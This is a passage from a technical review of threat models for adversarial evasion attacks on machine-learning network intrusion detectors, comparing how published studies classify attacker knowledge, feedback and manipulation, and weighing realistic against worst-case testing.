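elShehaby and Matrawy used feature-space changes and full knowledge of the model in their retraining tests for a third reason. They wanted to pair the strongest attacker with the simplest form of retraining, on the grounds that a defence that worked there should also work against more limited attackers. They don't claim that such an attacker is likely, and elsewhere in the paper they call feature-space attacks highly impractical. Classifying their experiment only as "feature space" would hide this purpose. Two separate entries, one for what the attacker can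 change and one for how the researcher simulated it, would avoid the confusion.

### What the five axes omit

Some details that the five axes leave out only make an existing level more precise. Others need an axis of their own because they can differ between two attackers who have the same level on all five.

| Missing element | Where it could go | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age of knowledge | Finer levels for training data, features and model | Full knowledge of last Monday's model |
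| Leverage | New axis | Can change duration but not protocol |
| Control of endpoints | Levels of the leverage axis | Runs the server as well as the malware |
| Other defensive layers | New axis for what the attacker knows about them | Knows that a firewall cuts off long connections |
| Cost | New axis for the overall budget; query limits as finer levels of feedback | Can afford to buy the detector |
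| Goal | New axis | Wants to hide one connection, or to overwhelm analysts with false alerts |

Age doesn't need its own axis because it is a property of each piece of knowledge, and those pieces can differ in age. An attacker might have a current list of features but a model that is two months old.

Leverage needs its own axis because two attackers who know the same features and both work through real packets may still be able to change different features. Which features an attacker can change depends largely on whether the attacker also runs the server that the malware contacts.

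Apruzzese and colleagues discuss other defensive layers mainly as a risk to an attacker who sends queries, but the disguised attack has to get past those layers too. For example, a longer connection might get past the detector but trigger a firewall rule. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat knowledge of defences as a separate category with three levels: the attacker knows the defence and its parameters, only the defence, or a list of possible defences. None of the 83 papers they gathered used this information, which they say matters more for attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

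The number of queries can partly measure the resources an attack requires. Money and skill are harder to assign to one axis, because the same budget could pay for a copy of the detector, a search for its training data, or more machines. *WAPP* (2026), which describes a system that learns web firewall rules from live traffic, has a dimension for the volume of attacks and the number of sources. Its attacker model also covers the attacker's goals, timing, knowledge, how sophisticated the requests are, and how quickly the attacker adapts.

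The attacker's goal is the most surprising omission, since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists goals, knowledge and capabilities as the usual parts of a threat model. But each new axis multiplies the number of profiles, and adding three goals and three levels of leverage would raise the total from 216 to 1,944. Goals also have no natural order, so attackers with different goals could never be ranked.

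### Attack trees

A profile lists an attacker's powers but doesn't show whether they are enough for an attack. An attack tree shows this by breaking a goal into smaller ones. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) explains that an attacker achieves an OR node by achieving at least one of the goals below it, and an AND node only by achieving all of them.

elShehaby and Matrawy built such a tree for evading an ML-NIDS. At the top is an OR node, because the attacker can change either features or packets. In outline, each option has several requirements:

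- To change features, the attacker needs access to the feature vector, knowledge of which features can be changed, and up-to-date knowledge of the model. An insider could supply the knowledge. Otherwise the attacker might guess some of the features and query the model, perhaps through side channels.
- To change packets, the attacker needs access to the packets and must keep both the connection and the attack working. The attacker must also handle side effects and work out which packets will produce the desired features, which again requires knowledge of the features and the model.

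The tree lists access to the feature vector separately from knowledge of the model. The second counting rule treats these as one power.

The tree also shows how quickly requirements add up. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of learning about the model from an insider and a 16% chance of doing so through side channels. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.20

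Suppose the attacker also has a 60% chance of identifying useful features and a 70% chance of keeping the malware working. The chance of meeting all three requirements is then

0.20 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08

elShehaby and Matrawy don't assign probabilities. They mark some of the lowest nodes as doubtful and others as having some feasibility.

Requirements often depend on one another. One leaked design document could reveal both the features and the model, which would make the attacker's chances better than the product of the separate probabilities suggests. Requirements can also conflict. An attacker may be able to slow down a flood of traffic or keep it effective, but probably not both at once. A tree that rates each requirement separately would not account for this.

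Random changes to packets are hard to place in the tree. elShehaby and Matrawy list them as a somewhat feasible route and say that these changes require no knowledge of the detector. But they also say that attacks through packets inherit the knowledge requirements of attacks on features. Both statements can be true only if random changes are an alternative to working backwards from the desired features, with an OR node joining the two.

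The tree covers only evasion, and it doesn't distinguish degrees of knowledge as the axes do. An attacker who knows a third of the features might meet the knowledge requirement for changing a flow's duration but not for changing its packet sizes.

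## Classifying published attacks with the five axes

Researchers often describe one attacker in a paper's threat model and simulate a different one in its experiments, so anyone classifying a published attack on the five axes needs to record both.

### A procedure for coding a paper

Coding a paper means choosing a level on each axis for its attacker. A coder can do this in three steps:

1. Record the powers that the researchers say the attacker has.
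2. Record the powers that the experiment uses. If a surrogate learned from the same flow records as the detector, the simulated attacker could read the training data, whatever the threat model says.
3. Mark an axis as "unstated" if neither the threat model nor the experiment reveals a level.

PLAA shows why the first two steps need separate entries. The attacker it describes doesn't know the features, but the attack program receives every value that the detector's model does. The coder would enter "none" for the stated level and "full" for the level used.

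The third step guards against false precision. Suppose that out of ten papers, four give the attacker read access to the training data, three rule it out and three don't mention it. The share of attackers with read access is then between 40% and 70%. A coder who entered "none" for the last three papers would report exactly 40%.

A paper that tests several attackers needs a row for each. If the attacker queries the detector, the coder should record both how many queries the researchers allowed and how many the attack used. For manipulation depth, it helps to note what the researchers changed, because the terms for it are still changing. For example, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues recently added the term "host-space" perturbations in *What is the Problem Space?* (2026).

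### Attacks published up to March 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues' survey of attacks published up to March 2021 lists 39 scenarios and gives the attacker's level on each axis. It doesn't count how many scenarios fall at each level, so the totals below are a new count of its rows.

| Axis | Number of scenarios at each level |
|---|---|
| Training data | None 33, read only 2, write only 1, read and write 3 |
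| Feature set | None 6, partial 11, full 22 |
| Detection model | None 19, partial 2, full 18 |
| Oracle feedback | Absent 27, limited 5, unlimited 7 |
| Manipulation depth | Problem space 5, feature space 34 |

The attacker knows the whole model in 46% of the 39 scenarios, can send unlimited queries in 18% and changes feature values directly in 87%. Sixteen scenarios share one profile, in which the attacker knows all the features and the whole model, has no access to the training data, sends no queries and changes feature values directly. The other 23 scenarios have 16 other profiles, so the survey covers only 17 of the 216 possible profiles.

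Apruzzese and colleagues also record whether the researchers considered if the altered traffic was still valid and malicious. The researchers did so in all five problem-space scenarios but in only 12 of the 34 feature-space ones.

The figure for unlimited queries depends on how Apruzzese and colleagues code feedback. They enter a dash when the attacker doesn't use the detector's output, even if the attacker could have. In 18 scenarios, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and could query a private copy. Counting these as unlimited feedback would raise the total from 7 to 25, or 64% of all scenarios.

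A few rows are also open to dispute. For the poisoning attack by Li and colleagues, the table lists partial knowledge of the features, while the discussion in the same paper describes full knowledge. The table also lists hundreds of queries for the attack by Han and colleagues, although in the 2021 version the attackers never saw the detector's output. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 version, which may differ.

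Apruzzese and colleagues consider attacks most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data or the model. Only one of the 39 rows fits this description. If the entry for Han and colleagues were coded from the 2021 version, their attackers who knew 50% or 75% of the features would also fit.

Apruzzese and colleagues see a positive trend towards realistic scenarios. The counts by year support this only in part.

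| | Up to 2018 | 2019 | 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Full knowledge of the model | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Unlimited queries | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Limited queries | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem space | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Tested on the outdated KDD99 dataset | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Researchers had largely stopped using KDD99 by 2020, and fewer assumed unlimited queries. But the share of scenarios in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model rose from 40% to 56%. Each period has so few scenarios that the rise may be chance, but there is no sign here that researchers were abandoning the assumption of full knowledge.

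### Comparing the axes with single labels

*Deep PackGen* (Hore, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives each of 14 published attacks a single label, and seven of these attacks are also in the 2021 table. The two classifications agree on the attacks by Wang and by Hashemi and colleagues, which *Deep PackGen* labels white-box and the 2021 table lists as involving full knowledge of the features and model.

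Apruzzese and colleagues record full knowledge of the model for an attack by Alhajjar and colleagues, while Hore and colleagues call the same attack grey-box. By their definition, a grey-box attacker knows nothing about the classifier but something about how it prepares its features. Hore and colleagues list a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation among the attack's methods. Both can work from a model's outputs alone, so the experiment may have needed feedback from the model more than knowledge of it. Recording the attacker's stated powers separately from those used in the experiment would show whether this explains the disagreement.

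In the 2021 table, another three attacks all assume partial knowledge of the features, no knowledge of the model and limited feedback. Hore and colleagues label two of them grey-box (Kuppa and colleagues; Han and colleagues) and the third, a reinforcement-learning attack by Apruzzese and others, black-box. The seventh attack is FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea. Hore and colleagues call it black-box, but one of its two rows in the 2021 table gives the attacker full knowledge of the features and the model.

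Hore and colleagues also classify a 2020 study by Zhang and others as white-box, although the three methods they list for it (Boundary, Pointwise and HopSkipJump) need only the detector's output labels.

### Partial feature knowledge, with and without feedback

*Investigating Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems in SDNs* (Aiken and Scott-Hayward, 2019) describes the only attack in the table that fits the most realistic profile. In an SDN, or software-defined network, central software controls how traffic moves. The attacker knows some of the detector's features and alters the contents of malicious packets to change those features. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, this cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

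Aiken and Scott-Hayward themselves report a much larger effect. They used a tool called Hydra to test a detector called Neptune against a SYN flood, which overwhelms a server with requests to open connections. Changing a few features cut detection of the flood from 100% to 0% with several classifiers.

These figures can't describe the same measurement. The 70% might be an average over several kinds of traffic or the result for another classifier, but Apruzzese and colleagues don't specify. Both accounts support the conclusion that an attacker with little power can seriously damage a detector, but the size of that damage is uncertain.

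Wu and colleagues studied an attacker with the same powers plus feedback in *Evading Machine Learning Botnet Detection Models via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their program adds redundant data to malicious packets and uses the detector's responses to learn which changes help it evade detection.

| | Aiken and Scott-Hayward | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | None |
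| Feature set | Partial | Partial |
| Detection model | None | None |
| Feedback allowed | Absent | Unlimited |
| Feedback used | Absent | Dozens of queries |
| Manipulation depth | Problem space | Problem space |
| Result, according to Apruzzese and colleagues | Detection fell from 99.9% to 70% | Almost 80% of samples evaded detection |

The two studies compared in the last row used different datasets and methods, so the difference between 30% and 80% evasion could have causes other than feedback.

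Apruzzese and colleagues say in their discussion that Wu and colleagues set no limit on queries, but in their table they enter "10s", meaning tens of queries. Both are correct, because the attacker was allowed unlimited queries and used tens, so a single entry would leave out either the budget or the number used.

The budget also affects how the success rate would change for a more cautious attacker. Suppose that 70% of samples evade detection after 20 queries each, another 10% after 200 and the rest never do. The average for a successful sample is

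(70 × 20 + 10 × 200) / 80 = 42.5

which would count as "dozens". An attacker with a limit of 50 queries per sample would succeed 70% of the time, not 80%.

Queries sent during training also matter. If a reinforcement-learning program were trained on the victim's detector with 30 queries for each of 1,000 samples, it would send 30,000 queries before disguising anything the attacker cared about. The coder should therefore record whether a reported query count, such as "dozens", includes training.

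### The review of attacks from 2022 to 2026

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed evasion attacks published from 2022 to 2026. They chose this period to see whether newer work had become more realistic, after an earlier survey criticised researchers for not properly checking that altered traffic was still malicious. Attacks published between April and December 2021 fall between this review and the 2021 table.

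To count as practical, an attack had to be black-box and change real traffic, and both the connection and the malicious activity had to keep working. elShehaby and Matrawy identify three ways to meet these conditions and give an example of each:

- blind changes to packets, by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024);
- side channels, by Ennaji and colleagues (2025);
- a surrogate trained on suitable data, in *Adv-Bot* (Debicha, Cochez and colleagues, 2023).

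They put "practical" in quotation marks because each attack has a limitation. Side channels, for instance, vary with network load and hardware, and the attacker needs long-term access to the network. They conclude that practical threat models are still rare. But they don't code every attack on each axis, so their review can't show whether the 46% with full model knowledge has gone up or down since 2021.

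elShehaby and Matrawy rate all three attacks as "complete" black boxes. This rating concerns knowledge of the model and says little about the other axes. The side-channel attack, for example, relies partly on readings that an outsider would struggle to get.

They also mark all three as preserving the malicious activity, but they say elsewhere in the review that existing problem-space attacks lack any evaluation of this, so the mark may record what the researchers intended. A coder should note whether the researchers ran the altered attack and confirmed that it still worked.

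### Two ways to code Adv-Bot

Adv-Bot disguises the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control. As elShehaby and Matrawy describe it, the attacker records traffic on the infected machines, trains surrogates on it and looks for changes that fool the surrogates. The attacker then makes those changes to real traffic without querying the detector. The changes affect only duration, packet count and byte count.

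elShehaby and Matrawy object that the paper assumes access to 50% of the target's training dataset, which they say an attacker could never get just by recording traffic. The attack has a different profile if this is right.

| Axis | As a complete black box | With half the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, only similar traffic from infected machines | Read access to half |
| Feature set | Partial | Partial or full, depending on how the data are stored |
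| Detection model | None | None |
| Oracle feedback | Absent | Absent |
| Manipulation depth | Problem space | Problem space |

Apruzzese and colleagues consider the first profile the most realistic, and they think any attacker is unlikely to have the power that the second requires.

The choice between them depends on what "50%" means. Researchers often split one public dataset between attacker and defender. If the attacker's half shares no records with the detector's training data, the attacker has very similar data but hasn't read the training data. If the surrogate learned from some of the same records as the detector, the objection is correct. elShehaby and Matrawy describe the surrogates as "trained independently", which better fits a split with no shared records.

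Even then, the data would probably be better than a real intruder could collect. In an office with 200 computers that produce equal traffic, malware on one could record about 0.5% of the total, and the attacker would need to infect around 100 to record half. Labels are a smaller problem, because the attacker knows which flows came from the malware and could assume that most others are benign.

Hore and colleagues, by contrast, consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker can get training data for a NIDS, because the attacker can silently record network traffic. This treats recorded traffic as the detector's training set, but the two may not even resemble each other if a vendor trained the detector elsewhere.

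### Blind changes and out-of-date detectors

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can still change packets in the hope of evading it. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) tested this against detectors that concept drift had made less accurate. The attacker could not see the detector, and so did not know that its accuracy had already fallen.

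The study used several years of packets recorded in a real organisation with more than 300 machines. It altered the malicious packets and compared how well detectors caught the altered and original versions. Its two case studies covered 8 days and 4 years, and used 48 detectors in total. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the alteration added a small amount of random padding to certain packets and kept them valid.

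The changes lowered the detection rate under concept drift, but in some cases they worked against the attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

The effect of padding depends on the model, as with the delayed packets in the office example. A detector that associates malware with short messages might rate a padded flow as less suspicious, while one designed to detect stolen data leaving the network might rate it as more suspicious.

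An average over many detectors can hide this risk. Suppose that 48 detectors each catch 90% of the original traffic, and that padding lowers this to 80% for 36 of them and raises it to 95% for the other 12. The average falls to about 84%, which looks like a success for the attacker. But an attacker usually faces one detector, and in this example padding has a one in four chance of making the traffic more likely to be caught.

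elShehaby and Matrawy tried the same kind of padding on four models of their own. It was inconsistent but could reduce detection performance. Their defence of removing or masking easily changed features countered it, except when they masked the features only at the time of classification and not during training.

On the five axes, the blind attacker's only power is the ability to change real traffic. None of the axes covers whether the detector is out of date, because that is a property of the defence. But the same attacker may do better or worse depending on the detector's age, so the coder should also note when the detector was last trained and when the test traffic was recorded.

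### Three attacks from 2026

The table applies the procedure to three attacks from 2026 that earlier sections described. It records the powers that the experiments used.

| Axis | Retraining test by elShehaby and Matrawy | Surrogate attack by Alatawi | Phantom state, by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unstated | Read, since the surrogate and detectors shared it | None |
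| Feature set | Full | Full | Partial, with guesses about the time windows |
| Detection model | Full, but up to two days old | Full for the surrogate, none for the other 14 detectors | None |
| Oracle feedback | Not used | Not used | Absent |
| Manipulation depth | Feature space | Feature space | Problem space, simulated by editing captures |

In the retraining test, elShehaby and Matrawy assume that the attacker has "somehow" obtained the knowledge needed to calculate gradients. They don't say whether this includes the training data, so the entry for training data is "unstated". Otherwise, the first day of the test matches the most common profile in the 2021 table. NetDiffuser, also from 2026, likewise combines full access to the model with changes in feature space.

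The study by Alatawi needs two rows, because one of its fifteen detectors was the surrogate itself. The altered flows evaded detection about 56% of the time on average, and 82% of the time against the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the average is

(15 × 56 − 82) / 14 ≈ 54%

The correction is small here because there were so many other detectors. With only two detectors, including the surrogate would change the average much more.

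The phantom-state attacker has the same profile as Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attacker. Depending on the traffic and the model, the detectors missed between 0% and 96% of the malicious windows they had previously caught. So a profile that Apruzzese and colleagues consider realistic can describe both an attack that fails completely and one that almost always succeeds.

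## Whether defenders should plan only for realistic attackers

An attacker's profile shows how hard the attacker's powers are to get, but reveals little about how much damage the attack will do. Defenders have to weigh both when deciding which attackers to prepare for. Apruzzese and colleagues advise them to concentrate on the small set of attackers who could plausibly exist, but much of the research on network detectors tests against an attacker who knows everything.

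### Ranking attackers by feasibility

The table summarises how Apruzzese and colleagues rank the possible attackers.

| Feasibility | What the attacker has | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Most realistic | The ability to change real traffic and partial knowledge of the features, with no feedback and no access to the training data | Average skill and little money |
| Feasible for some | Free use of a purchased copy of a commercial detector | Identifying and buying the product, and imitating the victim's network |
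| Unrealistic | Full knowledge of the features, feedback from the victim's own detector, or access to an in-house detector's model or training data | Breaking into the protected systems that hold them |
| Most unrealistic | Access to a commercial detector's model or training data, or the ability to change feature values directly | Breaking into the vendor or into the detector itself |

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that every attack in the ranking is possible. The less realistic ones take more resources, which may put attackers off.

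Apruzzese and colleagues base the ranking on reasoning about how organisations deploy detectors, not on counts of how often attackers have obtained each power or estimates of the effort or money it took. The order also depends on the organisation. For example, full feature knowledge moves from the third row to the first if a company runs open-source software with its default features.

### The argument for realism

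Apruzzese and colleagues' case for concentrating on realistic attackers can be set out in four steps:

1. Defenders have limited time and money.
2. Attackers can rarely get certain powers, such as a copy of the trained model.
3. Preparing for attackers with those powers takes resources away from likelier threats.
4. Defenders should therefore give priority to attacks that don't need those powers.

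They add that the sheer number of papers on adversarial attacks could persuade defenders that every ML-NIDS is unreliable, which they consider false.

Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a study of companies that knew about attacks on machine learning but gave them low priority because no defence worked well in practice. They take this as a sign that most research considers unfeasible attacks. This is weak evidence, since a company can lack a good defence against a feasible attack.

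The four steps support an order of priority. They don't show that defenders should ignore rare attackers, because a rare attack may do enough damage to deserve attention. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a formula for this trade-off. A robust model is one that attackers can't easily fool, but it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of a normal model, p the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, and leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

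z < p × A

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and they advise most companies not to build one.

They acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs r times as much, their equation gives

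z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

With r = 10, the robust model in the example would be worth having even at 86.3% accuracy.

For a NIDS, p is probably tiny. Suppose benign flows outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, and attackers disguise one malicious flow in 1,000. Then about one flow in a million is an adversarial attack, and giving up one percentage point of accuracy would be worthwhile only if a successful attack cost about 10,600 times as much as an ordinary error. Most ordinary errors are false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss one, 10,600 of them take about 880 hours, and a serious intrusion could easily cost more than that much labor. The answer depends on p and r, and nobody has measured either for attacks on NIDS.

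Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' software. A NIDS vendor arguably belongs to the last group, so the advice for a vendor may differ from the advice for its customers.

### The argument for worst-case testing

Secrecy can fail, which is the concern behind Kerckhoffs' principle and one reason to test against a very strong attacker. A defender who has tested only against outsiders won't know how much damage an attacker could do with a leaked model.

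Someone who favours realism could reply that the principle suits encryption better than detection. A good cipher stays secure when everything except the key is public. Apruzzese and colleagues consider every machine-learning algorithm vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so a detector may never meet that standard. Retraining can work somewhat like changing a key, but only if the new model differs enough from the old one. This is a good reason not to demand that a detector withstand full disclosure, but defenders still need to know how much disclosure would weaken it.

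Worst-case testing can also save effort, because the strongest attacker's best result is an upper limit for every weaker one.

However, the limit may be too high to be useful. Suppose an attacker with full knowledge evades detector A 40% of the time and detector B 60% of the time, while a realistic attacker evades A 30% of the time and B only 5%. Both of the realistic attacker's rates are below the limit, but a defender who compared only the worst cases would choose A, which the realistic attacker evades six times as often as B.

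Defenders also don't see the attacks they miss. Suppose attackers send 900 ordinary malicious flows and 100 disguised ones, and the detector raises alerts on 95% of the ordinary flows (855) and 20% of the disguised ones (20). Disguised flows are 10% of the attacks but only 2.3% of these alerts, so records of past alerts would make disguise look rarer than it is.

This is a good objection to treating alert counts as measures of risk, but it applies equally to every imaginable attack, so it doesn't help defenders decide which unseen attack to spend money on. Investigators also discover some intrusions by other means, such as the damage they cause, so if they never found disguised traffic, that would be some evidence that it is rare.

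### What three papers from 2026 can show

Two papers from 2026 deliberately give the attacker full knowledge of the model, and a third gives the attacker no access. These choices support different kinds of conclusions.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, call their threat model "intentionally generous" to the attacker. They reason that if a detector holds up against an attacker with full access, it should be even more useful against realistic ones. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its input.

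The most robust design was a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation. With changes of up to half a standard deviation per feature, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network and more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks, even though those had trained on adversarial examples. The simple network also took about 8 seconds to train, compared with 37 seconds for the deepest one with all 123 features and no adversarial training. If this result holds up, it weakens the third step of the realism argument, because some preparation for strong attackers takes no resources away from anything else.

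But the test may not give an upper limit. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops showing the attacker which way to go. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and its gradient there is also zero. Consider a simple model that uses only the scaled duration d:

score = 0.70 − 0.5 × max(0, d − 0.05)

The example flow lasts 2 seconds, so d = 0.02 and its score is 0.70. The gradient is zero, so FGSM changes nothing, and the flow still raises an alert at a threshold of 0.6. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but stretches the flow to 32 seconds lowers the score to 0.565 and avoids the alert. The example shows how an attacker with gradients can do worse than one without, though PGD might avoid this problem because it starts from a random point.

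If gradient masking explains the result, the model seems robust partly because the attacks failed to find changes that would have worked. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only FGSM, PGD and BIM, which all follow gradients, so their experiment supports a claim about those three attacks rather than about every weaker attacker. Testing attacks that need no gradients, or examples made on a surrogate with a different activation function, would show how much of the advantage remains.

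*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* states the claim about upper limits explicitly, saying that models which withstand attackers with full knowledge will necessarily resist weaker ones. The table shows the accuracy of the paper's three detectors on an internet-of-things dataset. The sizes in the table are the largest change allowed to any feature, in standard deviations.

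| Detector | What the attacker had | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | The model itself | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| Recurrent network | The model itself | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | The feed-forward network as a surrogate | 100.0% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Testing a detector against an attacker with full knowledge doesn't necessarily reveal the most damage an attacker could do. At the smallest size of change, FGSM left the feed-forward network's accuracy at 95.5%, while PGD, with the same knowledge, lowered it to 85.4%. A better method might lower it further.

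The random forest did worst at the smallest changes even though its attacker had the least knowledge. An attacker with a copy of the forest could have used the same examples, so this doesn't contradict the principle. But the forest's figures are only a minimum estimate of its vulnerability, while the paper treats the two networks' figures as a maximum.

The forest may also have collapsed partly because its inputs included each flow's identifier and timestamp. Ahmad and Ahmed remove timestamps and similar fields because these can let a model classify almost perfectly from details of how the dataset was recorded. A forest that had learned when each attack took place could fail when the timestamp changed slightly. An intruder would gain nothing from exploiting this in a working network, because attack times learned from one recording would not help the detector there.

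The paper's assumptions do not justify its recommendation of the feed-forward network for production use. The attacks changed feature values directly. The paper says the changes are small enough that an attacker could plausibly make them, but elsewhere it says the altered records would correspond to broken packets. The experiment shows that the forest was highly sensitive to small numerical changes, but it does not show which detector would best withstand altered traffic.

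Ahmad and Ahmed take the opposite approach in their paper on BARS, a method for choosing features that cause fewer false alarms. Their attacker can't see the training data, the model or the chosen features, and doesn't adapt to the detector. They also assume that new malicious traffic comes from the same attack families as the training data. They chose this scope because most malicious traffic that organisations observe belongs to known families. That is a sensible reason to study false alarms, which take up analysts' time every day, but observed traffic can't show that adaptive attackers are rare.

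On the UNSW-NB15 dataset with 20 features, BARS lowered the false-positive rate from 38.0% to 32.2% compared with the method it builds on. The share of attacks it caught also fell, from 99.3% to 97.1%, so the share it missed rose from 0.7% to 2.9%, although Ahmad and Ahmed describe detection as preserved. Both results come from a single test, so chance may explain part of the difference. They also describe only attackers who make no effort to hide.

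Ahmad and Ahmed argue that an adaptive attacker would have to compromise the model or probe it in ways that defenders could detect. They overlook guessing, which was enough to evade Kitsune more than half the time in Han and colleagues' experiment. An attacker could also run BARS on a public dataset to predict which features it would choose. Ahmad and Ahmed are more convincing when they say that a flood of traffic can't look benign and remain a flood.

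### Evidence from practitioners and incidents

Evidence about real attackers could help decide how much weight the realistic profiles deserve. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, it notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This supports giving gradient attacks a low priority, although some attacks may go unseen. Attackers can also disguise traffic without gradients, for instance by making blind changes to packets, so the lack of evidence for gradient attacks doesn't show that they leave detectors alone.

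For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems. Only 4.1% described access that would allow evasion with full knowledge of the model. The share rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement of access to the model. 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. By comparison, the attacker knows the whole model in 46% of the scenarios in Apruzzese and colleagues' survey of attacks on NIDS.

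Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
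| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the attacks need a few hundred queries, but few systems set their query limit in that range. An attack that needs 500 queries would fail against systems that allow fewer than 100 and would work against those with no limit.

These results support the second step of the realism argument for AI systems in general, but they are less informative about NIDS. Only 13.7% of the respondents worked at cybersecurity companies, and many of the systems probably exist to answer outsiders' requests, which a NIDS doesn't. The figures also cover only outsiders' access, not that of employees and clients, and an attacker with a foothold in the office may gain an employee's access. Grosse and colleagues warn that real threat levels may be higher, because people can report only the channels they know about.

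Incident records come closer to showing what attackers do. MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases described as real-world attacks, taken mainly from ATLAS, and asked who had carried them out and why.

| Kind of case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Academic tests | Copying a translation service; avoiding face recognition with a printed patch on a hat; fooling a system that recognises speakers |
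| Weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed | Evading Cylance's antivirus software; evading Proofpoint's spam filter |
| Exposed data | A face-recognition company left its training data and code open to anyone |
| Commercial dispute | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied |
| Crime | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million |

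Only the last case is clearly a malicious attack, and its fraudsters impersonated real people rather than making small calculated changes to an input. None of the eight involves network traffic. The full catalogue may still include such cases, because Raff and colleagues left out cases with no other published account.

The two security products are the closest parallels to a NIDS. Cylance sold its software to home users, so anyone could take a copy apart. People who did found a list that the software used to avoid false alarms, added text from it to malicious files and got those files classified as benign. Raff and colleagues count this as an attack with full knowledge, and as one of the few cases where robust machine learning is almost unavoidable. Proofpoint's filter added data about its decisions to the emails it processed. Outsiders trained a surrogate model on this data and used the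 surrogate to create examples that fooled the real filter.

In both cases, outsiders gained powers that Apruzzese and colleagues rank as hard to get. The Cylance case fits the ranking less well, because the ranking puts knowledge of a commercial model in the bottom row on the assumption that the attacker must break into the vendor or the detector. A NIDS is harder to buy and study than home antivirus software, so the same approach would take more effort. Two disclosures don't show how often criminals do this, but they do show that a vendor shouldn't treat full knowledge of its product as a purely theoretical danger.

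### When the ranking might change

Attackers often have easier ways to reach their goals than fooling a model. Raff and colleagues give the example of malware writers, who can use ready-made tools that scramble a program's contents instead of calculating adversarial changes. But if companies improve only their ordinary security, Raff and colleagues expect these other routes to become harder, eventually leaving fooling the model as the easiest one. They therefore recommend that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans.

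The feasibility ranking depends on cost and skill in the same way. If buying and setting up a copy of the victim's detector became much cheaper, the second row of the ranking would move closer to the first. AI tools might lower the skill or money an intruder needs, but none of the 2026 papers discussed here measures whether they do for attacks on ML-NIDS.
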